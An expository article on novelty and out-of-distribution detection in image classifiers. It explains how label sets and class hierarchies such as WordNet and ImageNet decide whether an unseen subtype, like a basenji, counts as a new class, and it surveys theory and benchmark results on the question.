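# How label sets and class hierarchies decide what counts as a novel class

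## What does it mean to say that an input belongs to a new class?

Novelty detection, in machine learning, is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a system has learned to tell apart. Whether an input is new in this sense depends on how finely those classes were divided before training. Suppose two programs sort pictures of animals, and neither was trained on pictures of a basenji, a small African hunting dog. One program separates dogs from cats, and the other separates 100 breeds of dog that don't include the basenji. Any label the breed sorter gives a photograph of a basenji will be wrong, so for that program the basenji belongs to a new class. The dog-and-cat sorter can correctly label the same photograph as a dog, so for that program the class is not new.

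Both programs are classifiers, which take an input and output one entry from a fixed list called the label set. The classes on the list are the known classes. Label granularity is how finely the list divides them, for example whether it has a single class for "dog" or separate classes for "husky" and "beagle". Engineers choose the list before training the classifier on examples that people have already sorted. An ordinary classifier has no entry for "none of these". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes this as the closed-set assumption, meaning that a model of cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed. Given a fox or a house, it still outputs "cat" or "dog".

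### The detection rule

A novelty detector is an extra step that engineers add to catch inputs from novel classes. Researchers also call this task out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition, and they call inputs from known classes "in-distribution" and inputs from novel ones "out-of-distribution". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed these overlapping fields in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and concluded that the two names refer to the same problem but have different testing conventions.

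*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, describes a detector that computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. The detector flags the input as novel if s(x) ≥ λ and otherwise keeps the classifier's answer. Some authors reverse the score, so that low values mean novel.

Almost all the research effort goes into the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed one that needs no extra training. A neural classifier computes a raw number z for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that sum to one:

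p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p. That value serves as a measure of familiarity, and one minus it is a novelty score. Suppose the breed sorter gives the basenji 0.34 for "Shiba Inu" and spreads the rest over other breeds. The novelty score is 0.66, and a threshold of 0.6 flags the picture. The dog-and-cat sorter might give 0.96 for "dog", a novelty score of 0.04. A threshold of 0.6 could never flag anything for the dog-and-cat sorter, because the larger of two probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.5, so the novelty score is at most 0.5. With 100 classes, the novelty score can reach 0.99. The number of labels therefore limits the novelty score, whatever the picture shows.

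Flagging an input matters because of what the system does next. The system may abstain, like the food classifier in Yang and colleagues' survey that rejects a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. It may ask a person, as Hendrycks and Gimpel want a medical model to do with difficult cases. A self-driving car cannot just abstain and has to move to a safe state. In the survey's example, it warns the driver and hands over control.

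### Measuring a detector: AUROC

Any single threshold trades missed novelties against false alarms, so researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random novel input a higher novelty score than a random known one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

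In a small example, three photographs of known classes get novelty scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two photographs of novel classes get 0.30 and 0.60. Pairing each novel photograph with each known one gives six pairs. The novel photograph at 0.60 scores higher than all three known ones, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two of them. The novel photograph has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

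Suppose the known photograph that scored 0.40 shows the basenji, which the test's designer had filed under "dog". A second designer, who divides dogs by breed, counts it as novel. The known photographs now have scores of 0.05 and 0.10, and the novel ones have scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. The novel photograph scores higher in all six pairs, so the AUROC is 100%, even though the detector and its scores haven't changed.

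AUROC is popular because it depends only on the order of the scores. This is useful because softmax values are poor estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They also tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, on pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes. Its average top probability on the scenes was a misleading 72%, but the AUROC was still 95% because the CIFAR-10 images usually scored even higher.

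### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a system's inputs can differ from its training inputs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) give the usual definitions in *ImageNet-OOD*. Let Y_tr be the set of training labels and Y_te the set of test labels. Semantic shift occurs when the two sets have no labels in common (Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅). Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of images changes, so that P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), but the relation between image and label, P(y|x), does not. Novelty detection usually means detecting semantic shift. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a good system should label it "dog" and not flag it as novel.

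By these definitions, the basenji is a semantic shift for the breed sorter, which should flag the picture, and a covariate shift for the dog-and-cat sorter, which should classify it as a dog despite its unfamiliar looks. Applying the definitions requires both lists of labels and a decision about what each label covers, neither of which the definitions provide. The lists can also be mismatched. If the tester labels the photograph "basenji" and the classifier's labels are "dog" and "cat", the two lists have no label in common, so the picture counts as novel under a literal reading even though the classifier is equipped to get it right. Checking for shared labels works as intended only if no class on one list contains a class on the other.

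Even the people who wrote a label list can be unsure where a class boundary lies. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine showing a cat to a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. "Cat" is not on the list, so this is a semantic shift. But the same training pictures would also have produced a usable classifier of animals and vehicles, and for that classifier a cat is an animal that looks unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues call this case a semantically grounded covariate shift.

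Some researchers define novelty without reference to labels. Valdenegro-Toro judges inputs by their closeness to the training data, so breeds missing from the training pictures are out of distribution even when the task is only to tell cats from dogs. Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that "distribution" should usually mean the distribution of labels, but that in high-risk work such as medical imaging a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a third approach, called failure detection, in which an image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly. Under that definition, a picture of a basenji would be in-distribution whenever the cat-and-dog classifier labeled it "dog", even if the breed was missing from the training data.

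Zhang and colleagues define out-of-distribution data formally, in terms of probability. Roughly, a source of data is out-of-distribution if almost all of its probability falls on image-label pairs that have practically no probability under the reference source. Cars, for example, are out-of-distribution for a collection of animals. Taken literally, the definition also covers photographs of basenjis labelled "dog" if the reference source never yields a basenji, and drawings of dogs if it yields only photographs. Yet the same paper treats images with covariate shift as in-distribution, so in practice the label list determines what counts as out-of-distribution.

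### WordNet and the two ImageNets

In image research, the lists mostly come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, each standing for one concept. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are two synsets. WordNet also places narrow concepts under broader ones, which makes it a class hierarchy. For example, the superclasses of "swan" include "aquatic bird", "bird", "vertebrate" and "animal". Test designers have had to work around faults in this hierarchy.

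ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by synset. The full version, ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. These classes overlap. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues (2021) found that the labels included both "chair" and "furniture", and that of two pictures of cows, one was labelled "cow" and the other "animal".

The organisers of an annual recognition contest selected 1,000 of these classes, with about 1.2 million training images, to make ImageNet-1K. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that they chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. A class may still have narrower classes beneath it, which the contest ignores. Some branches are divided much more finely than others. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*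 (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Relative to this list, an unlisted dog breed is a novel class, but a pitcher and a catcher both belong to the existing class of baseball players. For the 2012 contest, the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, so a breed could be outside the label set one year and inside it the next.

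### Near and far novelty

A basenji resembles the breeds on the list far more than a teapot does, and most researchers want to test detectors on the two cases separately. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call novelty near when known and novel inputs are meaningfully similar, and far when they are unrelated. A medical system will often see a patient with an unusual combination of diseases (near) and only rarely the output of a broken sensor (far). Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of novel test data is "itself a subjective design choice".

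Novel data is much harder to detect when it is close to the known classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) studied classifiers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Several earlier methods had reached an AUROC close to 99% when the novel data was photographs of house numbers, but the best earlier figure was about 85% when it was CIFAR-10. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% by starting from a model trained on ImageNet-21K. For an ImageNet-1K classifier, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84% on NINCO, a hand-picked near set, and 97% on pictures of textures.

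These papers use "near" in different senses. Fort and colleagues judge nearness by the meaning of the labels, so trucks and frogs are near the vehicles and animals of CIFAR-100, but digits are not. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near sets have only semantic shift, and far sets also have an obvious change in how the images look. *MultiOOD* (2024) similarly treats classes held out from the same dataset as near and other datasets as far. By this definition, a held-out class can be near without resembling any remaining class.

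Others measure how far novel classes are from known ones. Winkens and colleagues train classifiers on both together and see how often they confuse the two. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They compute four distances between datasets from those numbers, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, middle and far groups. The house numbers fall in the middle group when the known classes come from CIFAR-100, and in the far group when they come from TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures.

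For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, because with 1,000 diverse classes they found the distinction "hard or ambiguous" to define by label. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. It is a sensible way to build a benchmark with levels of difficulty, but if "near" means "hard to detect", the finding that near classes are harder to detect is true by construction. The near and far labels also become unstable. Valdenegro-Toro's notes, which draw on the first *OpenOOD*, list the nature photographs of iNaturalist and the mixed images of OpenImage-O as near to ImageNet, while version 1.5 lists both as far.

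A new class that resembles known ones (a near class) is not always harder to handle than a far one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) studied object detectors, which must locate each object in a scene as well as name it. Its near classes were chosen by hand for their resemblance to known ones, such as foxes and zebras for a system that had learned dogs and horses. The detectors located these near objects more easily than far ones but mistook them for known classes more often.

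## Is an unseen dog breed a new class?

Researchers disagree about whether the basenji is new to the dog-and-cat sorter. By Valdenegro-Toro's definition it is, because the breed is missing from the training data. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They call it "inappropriate" to treat an unseen breed as novel for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single class for dogs. But they accept an unseen breed as novel for ImageNet-1K, which lists more than a hundred breeds.

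Valdenegro-Toro argues that a detector should warn about any input unlike the model's training data, because the model is reliable on inputs like that data but little better than guessing on others. Long and colleagues argue that a network that never needed to tell breeds apart gives a detector no way to notice a new one, so a test that demands this is unreasonable. Their argument assumes that the labels determine which differences a trained network responds to, which experiments can check. Whether a user would want the basenji flagged is a separate question.

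### The semantic difference space

Long and colleagues begin with a simplified world. Every input is a list of d numbers, and each known class is a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution) with the same spread as the others. Let μ_i be the centre of class i and k the number of classes. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that can be built by adding and scaling the differences between class centres:

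S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}

All directions at right angles to S make up the covariate space.

This invented example describes each animal by two numbers, snout length and tail curl. The average cat is at (2, 2) and the average dog is at (8, 2). They differ by (6, 0), so S contains only the snout direction, and tail curl belongs to the covariate space. Basenjis, which have tightly curled tails, are at (8, 9). They differ from the average dog by (0, 7), which has no component in S. If the known dogs are split into beagles, centred at (8, 1), and huskies, centred at (8, 3), the two centres differ by (0, −2), so tail curl enters S even though the animals are the same.

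A list of k classes yields at most k − 1 independent differences. S is a single line for the dog-and-cat sorter. For a sorter of 100 breeds, it can have up to 99 dimensions. If there are far more classes than input dimensions, S may fill the whole space and leave no covariate space.

Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier, which computes the raw number for each class as a weighted sum of the inputs. If two classes, known or novel, have centres μ_a and μ_b, and μ_a − μ_b has no component in S, then the classifier's outputs for the two classes follow the same distribution, however far apart the clouds are in the covariate space. In the example, the dog-and-cat sorter's outputs for basenjis have the same distribution as its outputs for ordinary dogs, so no novelty score computed from those outputs can separate them.

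The proof follows the weights during training. Rotate the coordinates so that some axes lie in S and the rest lie in the covariate space. Along a covariate axis j, every known class has the same centre, so the coordinate x_j carries no information about the label. For the weight w that links x_j to class i, the slope of the training loss is then

Cov(p_i, x_j) + λw

where p_i is the softmax value for class i and λ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Training moves w against this slope. If the covariance has the same sign as w, both terms push w towards zero. With a step size of η, each step multiplies the size of w by at most √(1 − ηλ), which is less than one, so the classifier ends up ignoring the covariate axes.

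This argument requires round clouds and a classifier that gives every class the same average softmax value throughout training, so the classes must be equally common. Long and colleagues also assume the sign of the covariance because its exact value is too hard to calculate.

The theorem's condition is necessary for detection but not always sufficient. In a classifier of cats, beagles and huskies, a curlier tail counts in favour of "husky". A basenji with a tail curl of 9 would get a higher softmax value for "husky" than a typical husky, and so a lower novelty score.

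### Four classes in four dimensions

Long and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with four known classes and four coordinates. The class centres differ only in the first two coordinates, so S is the plane of those two. In each of the last two coordinates, every centre has the same value, a fixed distance σ.

They first gave a novel class the same first two coordinates as a known class, (σ, σ), and varied the last two from (σ, σ) to (−σ, σ) and (−σ, −σ). The AUROC stayed at about 50%. When they moved the novel class to (0, σ) in the first two coordinates, the AUROC rose to between 73% and 80%, and changes in the last two coordinates again made no difference. The trained classifier's weights for those two coordinates were close to zero, as the proof predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, they also varied the size of the shift within S, and the AUROC of the softmax score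 rose from 59% for a shift of a quarter of σ to 81% for a shift of σ. A novel class can therefore differ from a known class within S and still be too close to it to detect reliably.

That earlier version tested only detectors that do not manipulate features. Here the features are the raw inputs, and a detector that compared them directly could have picked up the change in the last two coordinates. The experiment therefore shows the information that reaches the classifier's output, which may be much less than the data contain.

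### From linear classifiers to neural networks

For neural networks, Long and colleagues define the semantic difference space as the set of input features on which the correct label depends. For a breed sorter these include ear shape and coat texture, while background and lighting belong to the covariate space. Theorem 2 limits how strongly a trained network f can respond to a covariate feature c within a region of inputs:

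|∂f/∂c| ≤ 4ε / (p_m · P · κ · (b − a)²)

Here ε is an upper limit on the average training loss, P is the share of known data that falls in the region, p_m is a lower limit on the density of c there, b − a is the region's width along c, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The bound approaches zero as the loss approaches zero.

The bound is weak where known data are rare, because P and p_m are tiny there, and unfamiliar inputs tend to fall in those regions. The theorem also assumes that the features vary independently, which is rarely true of photographs. If most huskies in the training pictures stand in snow, a network can lower its loss by responding to snow, even though snow isn't part of what "husky" means. The case for real networks therefore depends mainly on experiments.

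### One hundred breeds, merged or separate

The most direct experiment uses ImageNet-1K, in which Long and colleagues count 126 dog-related classes. They picked 100 of these at random as known breeds and held out the other 26. They then trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, in two ways. The "separate" network learned one class for each of the 100 known breeds. The "merged" network also learned 100 classes, made up of one "dog" class covering all 100 known breeds and 99 randomly chosen non-dog classes.

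In the breed test, a detector had to separate new pictures of the known breeds from pictures of the 26 unseen breeds. In the object test, the novel pictures showed non-dog classes that neither network had learned. The table gives the average AUROC over nine training runs for four of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Unseen breeds, merged | Unseen breeds, separate | Unseen objects, merged | Unseen objects, separate |
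|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 51.6% | 73.9% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Energy (combines the raw numbers for all classes) | 52.5% | 76.2% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Nearest neighbour (distance to training pictures in the network's features) | 50.4% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 97.9% |
| GradNorm (uses the gradients that an input produces) | 50.3% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 94.3% |

On unseen breeds, all ten detectors scored between 50% and 53% with the merged network. With the separate network, nine scored between 70% and 76%, and GradNorm scored lower. Five other methods, which change how the network is trained, scored 50% to 53% after merged training and 74% to 77% after separate training. Repeating the experiment with other random choices of unseen breeds changed the results little. Even with breed labels, the better detectors rank about one pair in four incorrectly.

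The object test is easier for the separate network, which has to distinguish objects from dogs, while the merged network has to distinguish unlisted objects from listed ones. Long and colleagues attribute the separate network's high scores to the absence of breed features in pictures of objects. This would also explain why detectors usually do well on far novelty.

The two training sets differed in more than label granularity. The merged network also trained on 99 classes of non-dogs, while the separate network trained only on dogs. If the merged class kept every picture of its 100 breeds, it was also about 100 times as large as any other class, which would break the theory's assumption of balanced classes. A cleaner comparison would keep the pictures and change only the labels. Long and colleagues did this for the whole of ImageNet-1K by merging classes that share a parent in the hierarchy,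 and detection became worse overall on existing test sets. Merging therefore probably does harm detection, but those test sets were not built from unseen subtypes of the merged classes, and some of the fall to 50% in the dog experiment may come from the other differences.

### Labels for objects and labels for styles

The same pictures can also be labeled by different properties. DomainNet contains pictures of the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick line drawings. Long and colleagues trained one network to name the object and another to name the style. They held out 50 of 350 object classes, along with the quick-drawing style.

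The ten detectors scored between 62% and 75% on unseen objects when the network was trained with object labels, and between 50% and 53% when it was trained with style labels. This fits the theory, since a network that only has to recognise that an image is a painting can ignore what the painting depicts. The network trained with style labels also had far fewer classes to learn, so the type of label was again not the only difference.

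The results for the unseen style fit the theory less well. With style labels, nine detectors scored between 82% and 97%, while the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 51% and varied widely between splits. With object labels, style belongs to the covariate space and the theory predicts scores near 50%, yet all ten detectors scored between 75% and 94%. One likely reason is that changing the style also changes the evidence for the object. A quick drawing of a dog has no fur and only a rough outline, so it lacks features that the network learned to use for "dog". The simplified theory requires differences in style to be at right angles to differences between objects, which is seldom true in practice.

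### Missing information and unused information

ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet pictures with added damage such as noise and blur, is an even clearer problem for the theory. The labels are unchanged, so the damage should lie in the covariate space, where a classifier ignores it. But the best detector reaches an AUROC of 86% on these pictures. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet-1K may bring "unintended factors" into the semantic difference space. That is plausible, but it makes the theory much less useful. If the space includes whatever a network happens to learn, nobody can determine it from the label list, so the list alone can't show that an unseen breed is undetectable.

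Long and colleagues built a separability probe to find out what a network's features contain. They run known and novel pictures through a trained network, then train a linear classifier on the resulting features to tell the two groups apart. Unlike an ordinary detector, the probe learns from some of the novel pictures, usually half. The table compares the probe with the best of ten detectors for a network trained on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard is a test set of classes that closely resemble the known ones, and ImageNet-V2 is a second set of photographs of the known classes.

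| Test set | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| NINCO | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.9% | 66.5% |

The gap on SSB-hard is almost 20 points. A vision transformer, which has a different architecture, also showed a gap, with 96.3% for the probe and 72.7% for the best detector. The probe still reached 95.4% with a tenth of the novel pictures, so it does not need many examples.

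A detector can thus fail because the features contain nothing that distinguishes the novel class, in which case no score computed from them can work, or because it doesn't use the distinguishing information they do contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes both failures and gives a reason for the second. Only a few feature dimensions help to identify novel inputs, and which ones help depends on the novel data, so a detector that has seen only known classes usually can't identify them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports the same kind of gap on other tests, between ordinary detectors and an "oracle" with access to novel data. It also describes a benchmark that mistakenly included a trained class in its novel set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%, so a poor score can also come from an error in the test.

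The probe can use any difference between two sets of pictures, including differences that have nothing to do with class. For example, it scores 98.7% on ImageNet-C, which contains damaged pictures of known classes. Some of its 96.8% score on SSB-hard could likewise come from differences in how people collected the pictures.

Merging labels does not always erase the difference between the merged classes, so the merged dog network may still hold breed information, even though the nearest-neighbour detector, which compares features directly, scored 50%, which suggests the information is missing. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, joined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five joint labels. By the end of training, the features had gathered into five tight clusters, each containing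 two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. A clustering algorithm recovered the ten classes from these features, and a linear classifier trained on the recovered labels was right on 93% of test pictures, about as often as a network trained on all ten labels. The small clusters remained even after 1,000 passes through the training data. The differences between them are small compared with the distances between the main clusters, so a detector could easily miss them.

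Pairs such as airplane and dog have little in common, so a network must learn to recognise each of them to get the joint label right, whereas breeds share the features that make them dogs. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses classes like the second kind, whose subclasses have both shared features and features of their own. When the network is trained on coarse labels, the parts that respond to shared features grow much faster, and by the end of training the network can hardly detect the subclass features. The merged dog class is more like this model than like the CIFAR-10 pairs, so missing information, or information too faint to use, is the likelier explanation for the scores near 50%.

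### Detectors trained without labels

Some detectors use no class labels, so nobody has to label the training pictures. Their designers train a network on a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph (as in SimCLR) or working out how far a picture has been rotated. The detector then flags inputs whose features lie far from those of the training pictures. This comes close to Valdenegro-Toro's idea of novelty as distance from the training data, but it leaves open which differences such a network learns.

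Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that the answer can exclude the labels entirely. Suppose an input has two independent parts, x_1 and x_2, and the substitute task depends only on x_1. A network that keeps only the information it needs for that task has features z with

I(x_2; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the classes depend on x_2, the features reveal nothing about them, a condition that Yang, Yu and Desell call label blindness. Training only on pictures from the known classes doesn't help, because selecting pictures by x_2 reveals nothing about x_1.

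For example, a network can match two altered copies of a photograph of a face by the person's general appearance, making little use of the mouth and eyebrows. A detector built on that network would then miss an unseen facial expression. The theorem describes an extreme case, because real features are seldom fully independent and real networks keep more than the minimum information. Fano's inequality, a standard result, extends the theorem to milder cases. The less information the features share with the label, the higher the lowest achievable error rate.

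To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell held out a random quarter of each dataset's classes as novel, so that known and novel pictures would be as alike as possible. They call this adjacent novelty. The datasets covered seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 dishes. A classifier trained with labels, with its softmax values used as the novelty score, reached an AUROC of 71% on faces, 69% on cars and 79% on food. The detectors trained without labels scored between 46% and 55% on faces and between 51% and 54% on cars. On food, SimCLR scored 61% to 64% and the others scored 50% to 53%.

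Yang, Yu and Desell also tested CLIPN, a detector based on a model pretrained on captioned pictures. It reached as much as 81% on cars and 85% on food, but no more than 59% on faces. They attribute the good results to the captions, which often name the dish or the make of the car and so act as labels.

Detectors trained without labels did better when the classes differed more in appearance, as in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yang, Yu and Desell consider these detectors acceptable where ignoring the labels would do no harm. If a system only has to detect whether a patient has any disease, for example, it doesn't matter if it treats a new disease like the known ones.

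The theorem also helps explain the merged dog network. A network can learn to tell dogs from other objects without learning about breeds, so with respect to breeds, the merged network is much like one trained without labels.

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) studies how much labels help a detector by comparing training with class labels to training that treats all known data as one class, the coarsest possible label set. In the paper's illustration, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Labels should help most with a third breed, the Scottish Fold, because its pictures would otherwise mix with those of the known cats. They should help less with dogs, whose pictures are separate from those of the cats even without labels.

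The analysis represents pictures as points in a network. Two points have a strong link if they are likely to be altered copies of the same original, and labels add links between pictures of the same class. From these links, Du and colleagues calculate the features that a model would learn and measure how well a linear probe separates known from novel pictures. Under their assumptions, the reduction in an upper bound on the probe's error is at least proportional to

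[1 + ‖A_OI‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

N is the number of known data points. A_OI records the links between novel and known pictures, A records the links among known pictures before labelling, and q records how strongly each picture is linked to the labelled classes. Double bars denote the overall size of each. When the novel pictures are closer to the known ones, A_OI is larger and so is the guaranteed gain.

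Experiments on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. When the probe trained on part of the novel set it would be tested on, labels raised AUROC from 86% to 89% for the near classes of CIFAR-10. For photographs of house numbers, AUROC was already above 99.9% without labels. Du and colleagues also trained the probe on a large collection of unrelated pictures, which is closer to real use because a designer can't know in advance what will turn up. Labels then raised AUROC by about 12 points, to 68%, for CIFAR-10 and by about 6 points for far novelty.

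Learning features with labels added only 3 points when the probe was trained on the novel pictures, because features learned without labels already contained most of the information required for the task. The gain rose to 12 points when the probe was not trained on those pictures, apparently because labels made useful differences already in the features easier to find.

These results also matter for Valdenegro-Toro's definition, because a detector that flags every breed missing from its training pictures needs features that distinguish breeds. Cat-and-dog labels do little to make a network learn such features, and training without labels produces them only if the substitute task requires them. The most direct remedy is to label the breeds, and then an unseen basenji is a new class by Long and colleagues' standard too.

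## Should an unseen subtype be recognised or rejected?

Even if a network can tell a basenji from other dogs, its designers still have to decide whether it should flag the basenji as new or accept it as a dog. It should flag the picture if its job is to notice new breeds, but not if it only has to find dogs. Researchers have built tests of both abilities, and the same pictures can be used in either.

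Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran one test in which unseen classes should be recognised and another in which they should be rejected. The first used CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses. They held out one class from each superclass during training and expected the classifier to name the superclass, so the correct response to a held-out tulip was "flowers". The second used iWildCam, a collection of pictures from wildlife cameras. They held out 40% of the classes and expected the detector to flag them. Under this procedure, the detector would have to flag the tulip too.

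### BREEDS: recognising unseen subtypes

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced a widely used set of recognition tests. They test, for example, whether a model that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognise a Dalmatian as a dog.

Santurkar and colleagues treated the classes of ImageNet-1K as subtypes and needed a hierarchy to group them. WordNet was a poor fit because it organises the meanings of words. It groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", gives some concepts several parents, and has a dog branch 25 times as large as its cat branch. The researchers therefore edited it by hand, removing abstract groups, giving every class a single parent and moving classes of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", to the same level.

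To make a test, they choose a level of this tree and use the groups at that level as the labels. They pick the same number of subtypes from each group and randomly assign half to training and half to testing. Both halves carry the group's label. In the Living-17 test, for instance, the network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then has to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs.

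The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the four tests. The number in each test's name is the number of superclasses.

| Test | Subtypes per superclass | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen subtypes, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
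| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on unseen subtypes. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, using labelled pictures of those subtypes. This recovered more than half of the loss, so the features already contained much of the necessary information, but the final layer had not learned to use it.

People coped much better with unseen subtypes. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid annotators pictures from two unnamed superclasses, then asked them to sort pictures of unseen subtypes into the two groups. The annotators were only slightly less accurate than on seen subtypes. On the same task, the best network beat them on seen subtypes but did worse on unseen ones. People can therefore recognise the groups by sight, which is some evidence that "dog" is a fair answer to expect for a papillon.

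The difficulty also depends on how the designers split the subtypes. Accuracy fell further than with a random split when they chose training and test subtypes from separate branches within a superclass, and less when the two sets shared a parent.

Researchers still use these tests. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which model what pictures of each class look like and choose the class that best accounts for the input. Among classifiers equally accurate on seen subtypes, the generative ones were more accurate on unseen subtypes, slightly on Living-17 and much more on Entity-30. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS method to vary only how common each group of classes is, so none of its test classes is new.

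### The same pictures scored both ways

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, scored one set of networks on both abilities. They trained each network from scratch on superclass labels, using two of the BREEDS tests and larger ones, including iNat-25, with 25 biological orders as superclasses and 3,427 species as unseen subtypes. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. Confidence is the average top softmax value, and the last column is the AUROC for using the top softmax value to separate unseen subtypes from seen ones.

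| Test | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 72% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% | 72% |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% | 74% |
| iNat-25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 56% |

The networks did poorly at both tasks. They often gave an unseen subtype the wrong superclass, yet their confidence fell much less than their accuracy, so low confidence was a weak sign of an unseen subtype. With a threshold that flagged 5% of seen subtypes, the softmax score detected 12% to 16% of unseen ones on the first three tests and 6% on iNat-25. A score based on distance in the network's features did slightly worse than chance on all four.

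Su and colleagues added noise, blur and other faults to pictures of seen subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it did for unseen subtypes. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 points for the damaged pictures, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. The drop in confidence therefore gives users a weaker warning for a new kind of dog than for a bad photograph, even when the classifier is wrong equally often.

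The Living-17 network's softmax scores of 72% are well above those of the merged dog network of Long and colleagues, which scored about 52% on unseen breeds. The number of subtypes seen in training probably explains much of the difference, since the merged network learned "dog" from 100 breeds and the Living-17 network from two. Su and colleagues found that networks were most overconfident on unseen subtypes of superclasses with few seen subtypes. For "dog", with 117 seen subtypes, confidence stayed close to accuracy. When they kept the number of pictures per superclass fixed and raised the number of seen subtypes from one to four, the gap in calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23.

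Varied training data may thus make an unseen subtype easier to recognise but harder to reject. A network that has seen many dog breeds is more likely to recognise a new one as a dog, but its scores for the new breed will then be similar to its scores for familiar ones.

### Is the class "dog" or "animal"?

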